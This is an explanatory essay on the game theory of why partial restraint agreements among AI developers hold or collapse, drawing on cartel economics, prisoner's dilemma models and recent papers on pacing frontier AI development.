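# Why partial restraint agreements among AI developers hold or collapse

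## What a partial restraint agreement is

Within nine hours in September 2026, the heads of four leading American AI developers publicly backed slowing work on their most capable systems (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Nobody comparable in China joined them, so an agreement built on those statements would bind some of the world's strongest AI companies and leave others free to carry on.

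A partial restraint agreement is one in which some AI developers, but not all, limit the speed or kind of AI work they do. The developers and countries that the agreement binds are its members. All others are outsiders, including those that refused to sign, were never invited, or came into existence after the others signed. The agreement can be a contract between companies, a joint public pledge, or a treaty under which governments impose the limits on companies in their territory.

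An outsider matters more the closer it is to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and their developers. A laboratory three months behind could lead the field by the time the members resume, while one three years behind can ignore the agreement without much effect. If every capable developer joined, members would only have to watch each other, but a partial agreement also has to survive competition from companies that never agreed to hold back.

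Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed agreements of increasing reach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that set off the September statements. He asked each company to start by giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. He did not insist on that order. Coordination among democracies alone would leave out every Chinese developer.

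### What members can limit

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, while training continues. A pause stops progress for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), formalizes this distinction. In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk that rises with its distance from the threshold.

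In the model, two evenly matched firms that start below the threshold and pace together race up to it, then advance with it at speed *g*. A firm that pauses above the threshold keeps the capabilities it has built, so the risk continues until safety catches up. If the frontier is 2 units above the threshold and *g* is 0.5, catching up takes 4 units of time.

AI developers can slow down in several ways, by limiting how they train models, what they release, and how far they use AI to build better AI. By the end of November 2026, for example, Anthropic had set some limits of each kind on its own.

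A limit on training can cap the computing power used to train one model, or set conditions that a developer must meet before training starts. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The draft principles for legislation in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would go further. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, they include capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of any model without matching gains in safety and security.

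Limits on release are the easiest for others to observe, since product launches are public. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. But a release limit does little about systems that a company uses only internally, so a developer that fully complied could still gain a long lead in private.

The newest target is the use of AI to build AI. Researchers call the extreme case, in which a system designs and trains its own successor, recursive self-improvement. Nobody has reached it, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve later ones, though safety and security staff can use the model in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines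 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributed the difference to the pressure of the race.

That difference affects how much a developer gives up by restraining itself. Amodei has argued that a developer loses little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast. If so, his own company could presumably have managed the 60 days. He has also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. The ranking makes sense because an honest developer gives up almost nothing under a ban on AI-designed pathogens, so nobody has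 much reason to cheat, though such a ban also doesn't slow any developer down.

None of Anthropic's measures is an agreement. Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently, so the company could drop any of them at any time without breaking its word to a rival. Anthropic itself had rated unilateral action low in June, writing that one laboratory can pause immediately but that doing so mostly changes who the front-runner is.

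### What "hold" and "collapse" mean

A partial restraint agreement holds if its members stay within its limits for as long as it requires and those limits keep slowing the frontier. If members obeyed every clause but an outsider overtook them, it would be odd to call the agreement a success.

An agreement that ends as its terms provide has not collapsed. If members agree to pause until a certain safety test exists, and resume once it does, the agreement has succeeded. This is one reason Anthropic argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without those terms, members will disagree about whether a developer that resumes training is breaking the agreement.

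An agreement can collapse when a member leaves openly, perhaps under a clause that allows it to. The others can then decide at once whether to continue without it. Secret cheating is harder to deal with, because the cheater stays in the agreement and benefits from the others' restraint. Both are forms of defection, which means doing what the agreement forbids, although a member that leaves by an agreed procedure has arguably not defected. Anthropic called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". A developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

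Members can also all comply with an agreement and still be overtaken by an outsider. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no purely American agreement could provide. The two differ mainly over how much time safety work needs. If Lifland is right, an agreement among American developers would either end before it had achieved much or last until China took the lead.

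Finally, an agreement may never take effect. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every developer made this promise, they could all be sincere and still nobody would slow down, because each would be waiting for the rest. Treaties often include this kind of condition as an entry-into-force threshold, under which nobody is bound until a stated number or share of parties has joined. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes the same standstill, with each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing down together.

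### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard name for this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In this game, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when they both act selfishly than when they both cooperate. In the version below, two developers choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first.

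| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to restrain or race. If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had restrained. Promising to restrain doesn't change this unless breaking the promise carries a penalty not included in these payoffs.

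*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. Four of them concern payoffs in the table: a large gain from mutual cooperation (the 3), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0), a small gain from exploiting a cooperator (the 5), and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (the 1). The fifth is trust. With the numbers above, trust does not help, because A races even if it is certain that B will not. If the 5 were cut to 2, restraint would become A's best reply to restraint, and A's choice would depend on what it expects B to do.

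AI developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and the players have no reason to cooperate because both earn more when both are unsafe. The risk of disaster turns the game into a dilemma. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair therefore does better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%.

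A developer that considers the danger remote has no use for an agreement, while one that considers it serious may badly want an agreement and still be tempted to cheat. That temptation can disappear when the danger is great enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and at a high enough hazard, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium because at least one would do better by slowing down.

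Developers also face each other again with every generation of models, so a company that catches a rival cheating can respond by racing from then on. In the numbers above, the cheater gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. If it cares enough about later rounds, it does better to keep its word. Economists call this repeated play, and it is the main reason agreements that no court enforces can survive.

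The threat of punishment fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so everybody cheats there. That leaves nothing to lose in the round before, so everybody cheats then too, and so on back to the first round. In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought it speculative that AI development had a definite finishing line, and said it might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also noted that extremely rapid progress could widen the gaps between companies. A developer that expects self-improving AI to give someone a lead that nobody can close is, in effect, expecting a last round.

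### Why cartels and labor agreements are useful comparisons

AI developers tend to compare restraint agreements to arms control. Amodei has cited Cold War caps on missiles, and Anthropic has cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. That treaty began with two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not competing for customers. Other cases offer better evidence about agreements among commercial rivals that also face competitors outside the agreement.

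A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition on price, output or other terms in order to raise their profits. Each member could earn more by secretly selling extra at the high price the others maintain, and members cannot easily see each other's sales. New firms can enter and undercut them, and in most countries courts will not enforce the agreement because it is illegal. Economists have spent decades studying why some cartels last for years and others fall apart in months.

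International labor agreements commit countries to minimum standards, such as a limit on weekly working hours. Governments have negotiated them since 1919 through the International Labour Organization. A country that adopts costly standards fears losing trade to countries that do not, much as American developers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. There is also a long public record of which countries ratified (formally bound themselves to) these agreements and which did not.

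The cartel comparison is weakest on what members gain. A cartel raises its members' profits, which they can measure. AI restraint mainly lowers risk, and a company cannot observe a disaster that its restraint prevented, so it is easy to doubt that the sacrifice achieved anything. Some critics would say the resemblance is closer. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suggested that the September statements might be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies already on top. If restraint did raise members' profits, it would probably last longer, and the public would have less reason to welcome it.

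The gains from cheating are also harder to reverse among AI developers than in a cartel. When a cartel member cheats, the others can cut prices until its extra earnings are gone. A company that secretly trains a model keeps the knowledge of how to build it, whatever the punishment, and can use that knowledge in later models. The evidence on cartels also comes largely from groups that the authorities caught, which may differ from those that were never caught.

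Labor agreements are an imperfect comparison because competition in AI moves faster. Labor costs change slowly, so a country that shortens its working week loses orders and factories over years, and its government has time to see what its neighbors do and change course. AI leads last months. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called a six-week delay very substantial. A labor convention can wait five years for enough ratifications and still be worth having, but if an AI agreement waited that long, several generations of models would be released and replaced in the meantime.

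## Why members are tempted to break an agreement

A developer that joins a restraint agreement gives something up immediately, such as a model it would have released or customers it would have won. The benefits come later, and only if the others keep their word. A member that cheats benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself, until they find out and respond. Whether it cheats depends on how much it can gain before then and how much it stands to lose afterwards. Economists worked out how to compare the two for cartels, and researchers have recently modeled the same comparison for AI developers that also fear a disaster.

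### The cartel condition

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) describe the textbook case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. In it, n firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they all charge an agreed high price, they earn a combined profit of π in each period, and each firm gets an equal share, π/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns the whole of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

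The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 treats a euro next period as worth 90 cents today, and a euro two periods away as worth 81 cents. A loyal firm's profits are therefore worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A cheater gets π once and then nothing. Loyalty pays at least as well as cheating if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which rearranges to

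δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9.

An agreement with more members is harder to keep because each member gains more from cheating and less from complying. A cheater in a cartel of two doubles its profit for one period and gives up half the market's profit in every later period, while a cheater in a cartel of four quadruples its profit and gives up only a quarter. Larger groups may also struggle to agree on terms, though Ivaldi and colleagues found little research on that.

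If the discount factor reflected only the interest rate, four firms could cooperate at any rate up to 33% per period. Ordinary interest rates are far lower, so the formula taken literally implies that almost every small cartel will last. This is too optimistic, partly because a "period" is however long a cheater can profit before the others react. If two firms can adjust their prices only every fourth period, the discount factor they need per period rises from 0.5 to 0.84. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) found that collusive prices and profits fall when the discount factor becomes more volatile, even if its average stays the same. A developer that has plenty of capital one year and is desperate for revenue the next may therefore be an unreliable member.

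Real members are also unequal. In a two-firm cartel, a firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, so one with a tenth of the market needs 0.9. The smaller firm has more customers to gain by undercutting its rival and less profit to lose if the cartel collapses. But a firm with lower costs than its rival is tempted as well, because it can still make money in a price war. An AI agreement could therefore be at risk from both a small member that gains most from a secret advance and a strong member that expects to win if the race resumes.

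Members have less reason to cheat in a growing market, because the future profits they would risk are large relative to today's. If demand doubled every period, the threshold for two firms would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This should help AI developers sustain an agreement, since their market is growing quickly, but growing markets also attract new competitors.

### From profits to safety

The same comparison applies to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, where a member gets 3 from mutual restraint, 5 from racing against a restrained rival and 1 from mutual racing. A member gains 2 by cheating once and then loses 2 in every later round. It keeps the agreement if its discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The cartel condition is the same fraction with π, π/n and 0 in place of 5, 3 and 1.

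Three of the five factors in Askell and colleagues' early account of AI cooperation reduce the patience that members need, by raising the payoff from mutual restraint (3) or by lowering the payoff from breaking the agreement alone (5) or from mutual racing (1). If the danger of disaster made mutual racing worth −1 instead of 1, for example, the patience threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

The fraction leaves out the payoff of 0 for restraining alone, because a member of a working agreement expects the others to comply. That payoff matters when a member has doubts. Askell and colleagues account for this by weighting each payoff by the probability p that the other side cooperates. With the reward for exploiting a restrained rival again cut from 5 to 2, a developer can expect 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p is above one half. If a betrayed developer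 got 0.5 instead of 0, restraint would be better if p were above one third. An agreement can therefore make up for a lack of trust by reducing what a betrayed member loses, for instance by letting that member resume work as soon as it finds evidence of cheating.

Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, because a little cheating is then enough to take the lead. This applies to the leading American companies, which Amodei puts only a few months apart.

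The number of members affects safety differently from profit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) restates the economist Thomas Schelling's point that if defection brings a fixed private gain and does a fixed amount of total harm, and each of N actors bears only about 1/N of that harm, then each actor gains less from its own restraint as N grows. The paper treats AI development as a dilemma of this kind if its payoffs meet certain conditions. This reasoning fits harms that are divided among companies, such as a loss of public trust in the industry, but not a disaster that puts every company out of business, because each would lose everything however many there were.

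### How fear of disaster changes the temptation

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that face such a total disaster. Safety advances at a speed *g*, and the more capable firm determines the risk to both. When a firm develops at full speed, its own profit grows at a rate α and its rival's shrinks at a smaller rate β. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race, and at *g*(α − β) if both advance only as fast as safety does.

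Slowing down together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth. Slowing down alone costs more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profit. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem compares these two costs with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The table uses their example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own behavior.

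| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms cannot pace together for good |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

At low risk, joint pacing breaks down because either firm can guarantee itself a better result by racing. A firm that races from the safety threshold is always at the frontier, since its rival can't go faster than full speed. It faces the same risk as if both were racing and earns at least as much. If both firms do better racing together than pacing together, each can therefore get more by racing than by keeping the agreement, whatever its rival threatens to do.

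For the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9 and start one firm at the safety threshold, with its rival slightly below. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress, the rival races until it catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In that case, slowing down gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so it races.

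If the rival would instead slow down after catching up, the same initial slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the model's formulas, more than 0.3448. The leader's best move therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, and slowing down does not by itself change the rival's plan. As a result, both racing and pacing can be equilibria under identical conditions. Two firms that expect each other to race will both race, though both would earn more by pacing. The gap between 0.3396 and 0.3448 is only about 1.5%, so in this example a small outside reward for slowing down first would be enough to make the leader do so.

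Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the reduction in risk outweighs the loss in its lead.

Firms in the model can also sustain pacing through an explicit threat that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk is low enough for racing to be a credible response, this arrangement holds exactly when joint pacing leaves each firm at least as well off as joint racing. Unlike the cartel, which needs a discount factor of at least 0.75, the arrangement has no minimum discount factor, because each firm sees its rival's speed and responds at once, so a cheater never gets a period of racing unanswered. Companies that can hide their internal models do get such a period, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

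Greater danger favors pacing. So does faster progress in safety, because members then give up less by waiting for it. If safety moved at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5. Faster safety also makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the case for pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect is smaller. Patience also favors pacing, but for a different reason than in a cartel. In a race, the frontier pulls further ahead of safety over time, so the worst risks come late, and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the risk were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would not affect the result.

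If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, a pause means a long and still dangerous wait during which profits don't grow. Beyond a certain distance, firms prefer to race, even if they would have slowed down together had they started earlier. Developers that wait for alarming evidence before agreeing to slow down may therefore find that an agreement is no longer in their interest.

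The cutoffs are high if racing is very profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 70% a year, a rival's full-speed development lowers it at half that rate, and safety moves at half of full speed. Joint pacing then beats joint racing only if the effective hazard is above 17.5% a year, or about a 16% chance of disaster every year. Many people who worry about AI would put the annual risk well below that. The bar is so high because the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain, and company leaders who say they fear for humanity presumably count some of it.

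The model has only two firms, and no new firm can enter, so it cannot show whether two members would keep pacing while a third developer raced past them, which is the central problem of a partial agreement. It also leaves out the cost of development, which would make racing less attractive. Because it fixes the speed of safety research whatever the firms do, it understates the benefit of an agreement that moves researchers from capabilities to safety.

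### Whether a pause is always the losing choice

Some opponents of a pause think this kind of reasoning fails for the most advanced AI, because repeated play deters cheating only while there are later rounds in which to punish it. Suppose that at some level of capability, a developer's AI starts to improve faster than anyone else's, and its lead grows until the others have to give in. The first developer to reach that level wins. It could get there in secret, so its rivals might find out too late to retaliate. No member can ever be sure that this isn't happening. If it pauses while a rival cheats, it loses everything, whereas if it races unnecessarily, it loses only the modest benefits of the agreement. They conclude that pausing is dominated, meaning that it is the worse choice whatever the others do, and that since every member can work this out, they all cheat early.

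A more concrete version of this argument is common in policy debates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND research report, models the race as a game that ends. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one develops AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a smaller probability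 x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

A country that accelerates against a restrained rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and bears the shared cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and racing is dominant. If c is larger, restraint is the best reply to restraint. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2, so racing is dominant when c is 1 but not when c is 3. Even if acceleration made victory certain, the gain would be only 4, because each country already has an even chance of winning when both show restraint.

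The claim that a pause is *always* dominated is therefore false in this model, since a pause is dominated only if the prize is large enough relative to the shared danger. But racing remains the best reply to racing at any value of c, because the country faces the shared danger anyway once its rival accelerates. The opponents are therefore right that a member should not restrain itself if it expects others to cheat.

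Their point about uncertainty can be tested with the same numbers. A very cautious decision-maker might pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what it got and what it could have gotten. Restraint risks a regret of 2 if the rival accelerates, and acceleration risks a regret of c − 2 if the rival would have held back. The rule therefore favors racing when c is below 4 and restraint when c is above 4. Uncertainty about a rival pushes members toward racing when the danger is moderate, including in some cases where mutual restraint would have been stable. It would do so at every level of danger only if the calculation left out the disaster.

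Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both agree to the baseline pace, and both accelerate permanently if either cheats. The agreement can hold even though the game will end, because nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, each country also receives 1 in every round before AGI arrives if both keep to the baseline pace, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. By their formula, the agreement then holds if the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below one half.

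This result holds only if mutual restraint has a higher payoff in the meantime than mutual acceleration. That may be true of governments that would rather not spend heavily on a race. It is doubtful for AI companies, whose products sell better as they improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace. If I swap the two payoffs, so that mutual acceleration yields 1 and mutual restraint yields 0.5, no arrival rate sustains the agreement with these numbers.

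The model also assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round. If that chance instead rises as research advances, members will eventually reach a round in which the threat of later punishment is too weak to deter cheating, and those who foresee this have a reason to cheat sooner. Opponents of a pause predict this early cheating, and it is a real danger. The danger disappears if the shared harm from racing is great enough that each member does best by showing restraint when the others do, even in a single final round. The dispute therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be, and how much more likely speed makes it, compared with the value of winning.

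Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose once between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of the system, based on surveys of AI researchers. Losing control would harm the winner along with everyone else. They value a safe victory at 1 and ask how bad losing control must be, on the same scale, before a state prefers to pause.

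The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, will both race if they consider the disaster less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will do what the other does. Above 8.9, each will pause regardless. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put the ratio well above 1.6, so mutual restraint can serve a state's own interest.

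When one developer is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, because the laggard sees its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a similar result, with the trailing player more drawn to unsafe development. In that experiment, however, only players who won or tied risked a setback, so a laggard that lost was spared.

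The model of Roussel and colleagues has two players and a single decision, and they expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is possible. The 15% risk is also an assumption about a technology that nobody has built. Leaders act on the risk they perceive, and a government that puts it at 1% would need to fear a far worse disaster before it paused. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government institutes as evidence that perceived risk is rising, but none of these shows how much a state would give up.

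Even when the danger is large enough that each member prefers restraint if the others show it, members must still trust one another to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart development once they stop. At high risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms can observe each other perfectly and know each other to be rational, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, left alone at the frontier, will prefer to stop too.

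Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is certain to end in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small. Sincere fear of the technology therefore doesn't prevent a race between firms that distrust each other.

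Public statements suggest that some AI leaders would accept restraint if their competitors did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *An easy coordination problem*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly the difficulty is, since Hassabis, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk are few, rich and well connected, and all say that AI is dangerous. She doubts that they have tried very hard, and thinks China's leader could be approached as well. Her post does not show that a deal is within reach, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who takes it as settled that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If these four mean what they say about the risk, they may be closer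 to a coordination problem, in which each prefers to keep an agreement as long as the others do, and talking can help them reach one.

### When a lead is decisive

Every threat in these models works only if the other members can still hurt a cheater after catching it. For the purposes of an agreement, a lead is decisive when their best response would hurt the cheater less than cheating helped it. A lead can be decisive in this sense without amounting to world domination, for example when a company's rivals can no longer win back its customers.

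Ivaldi and colleagues studied a commercial version of the problem, in which each period there is a probability ρ that one firm makes an innovation so drastic that it drives its rival out of the market. Because the agreement may end this way, keeping it is worth less and a price war is a weaker deterrent. The discount factor that two firms need to sustain the agreement rises from 1/2 to 1/[2(1 − ρ)]. With a 10% chance of a knockout per period it is 0.56, and with a 50% chance it reaches 1, which no firm is patient enough to meet. For four firms the same reasoning gives 0.75/(1 − ρ), which reaches 1 when the chance is only 25%. If a period is one generation of AI models, four developers that expected a knockout once in every four generations could not sustain a cartel-style agreement.

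AI is a harder case than this formula suggests. The formula gives a cheater and a loyal firm the same chance of the knockout innovation, but a developer that secretly races improves its own chances. The rules of the AI race experiment show how strong the temptation can be. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps per round, and safe development 1 step. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player who is further ahead at the end takes a prize of 100 units, whereas a round of development earns at most 2.4. A player who chose the unsafe option just once, against an opponent who never did, would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Unless the risk of a setback is high, the opponent's reaction matters little by comparison if it comes too late to close the gap.

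In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a lead is never decisive. A cheater that gets ahead earns more, but the race that follows still lowers its profit and exposes it to disaster. The threat to race deters cheating partly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the race has no finishing line. Askell and colleagues thought that discontinuous progress, in which one system suddenly brings years of progress, would remove this protection. Their example was a company more than a decade ahead in the tools of cyberattack and defense. They added that fast progress without a sudden jump could have a similar effect, by making development more like a game that companies play only once.

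A lead large enough to end commercial competition might still not settle a contest between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should reach superintelligence first and use its lead to set the terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war before the lead became overwhelming. Other writers have proposed that states deliberately make a milder threat, to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers if the rival broke away. Such a threat could deter a government even if the finished technology would be decisive, because the attack would come before the rival could finish it. American companies cannot lawfully bomb or hack each other's data centers, so a group of them has to rely on catching a cheater while its lead is still small enough to close.

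## How many developers will join

A developer that never joins can race openly, while a member that cheats has to hide its work and can expect a response once the others find out. The outsider also benefits if the members' restraint makes AI safer. Each developer would therefore rather let the others hold back, so a partial agreement can fail before anybody has signed it. Economists call this free riding. They first worked out how many participants would join a cartel, and later did the same for environmental treaties.

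### When a group is stable

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of n identical firms. Of these, k form a cartel and choose the price that maximizes their joint profit. The other firms take that price as given and sell as much as they like. The cartel has to sell less to keep the price up, so an outsider always earns more than a member, although both earn more than they would without a cartel.

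This might seem to doom every cartel, since any member could quit and become an outsider. But when a member leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price falls. The member should therefore compare its present profit with what an outsider earns beside the smaller cartel. Write D(k) for a member's profit and C(k) for an outsider's when the cartel has k members. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

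C(k − 1) ≤ D(k).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

D(k + 1) ≤ C(k).

A stable coalition meets both conditions. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that one always exists if the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with one firm and adds another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. A firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving, so the coalition is stable once no other firm wants to join. The proof fails for an industry of infinitely many tiny firms, where leaving is always profitable because one departure doesn't change the price.

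However, a stable cartel may barely raise profits. In their worked example, the only stable size is three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. If there are ten firms and each would earn 100 without a cartel, their formulas give each of the three members 102.3 and each outsider 104.7. A member that left would earn 102.0, so it stays, and an outsider that joined would earn 104.2, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would earn 133.3.

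Whether outsiders do better depends on the kind of competition. In a University of Warwick working paper, Posada modeled firms whose products differ and found that free riding does not necessarily arise.

Even if a stable cartel exists, firms may fail to form it. In *A simple model of imperfect competition*, Selten (1973) let firms decide simultaneously whether to take part in cartel talks. Those that take part can sign binding sales quotas, so nobody can cheat and the only obstacle is getting firms to take part. In his units, a cartel of all n firms earns 1/4, or 1/(4n) each. If one firm stays out while the rest form a cartel, it earns 1/16. With four firms, each member of the full cartel also earns 1/16, so nobody gains by staying out. With five, each member earns only 1/20, so a firm gains by staying out if the other four form a cartel.

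In Selten's model, a cartel is certain with two to four firms. The probability falls to about 22% with five, about 1% with six or seven, and less than 0.1% with eight or more. With five firms, a cartel of four would still earn its members more than no cartel. But every firm would prefer to be the outsider, and because the firms are identical, there is no basis for choosing which one it should be. Selten expected the dividing line between few and many firms to move with costs and demand, so five has no special meaning for AI, but the difficulty of choosing who stays out would remain.

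### Ten developers

The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a developer that restrains itself loses 1 unit, and each of ten developers, including that one, gains 0.3. A developer acting alone would lose 0.7 overall, so nobody acts alone. If k developers join an agreement, each member nets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gains 0.3k.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
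| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders |

Four developers will join. A fifth would net 0.5 as a member but would leave, because the other four would still come out ahead by continuing without it, and it would get 1.2 as an outsider. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would give up and everyone would get 0. Each of the four stays because it gets 0.2 by staying.

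This depends on what the fourth member expects the other three to do. If it thought they would carry on at a loss, it would leave and collect 0.9, so a vow to continue whatever happens makes an agreement easier to abandon. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) assumes that when a country leaves a climate agreement, the remaining members choose whatever policy is then best for them.

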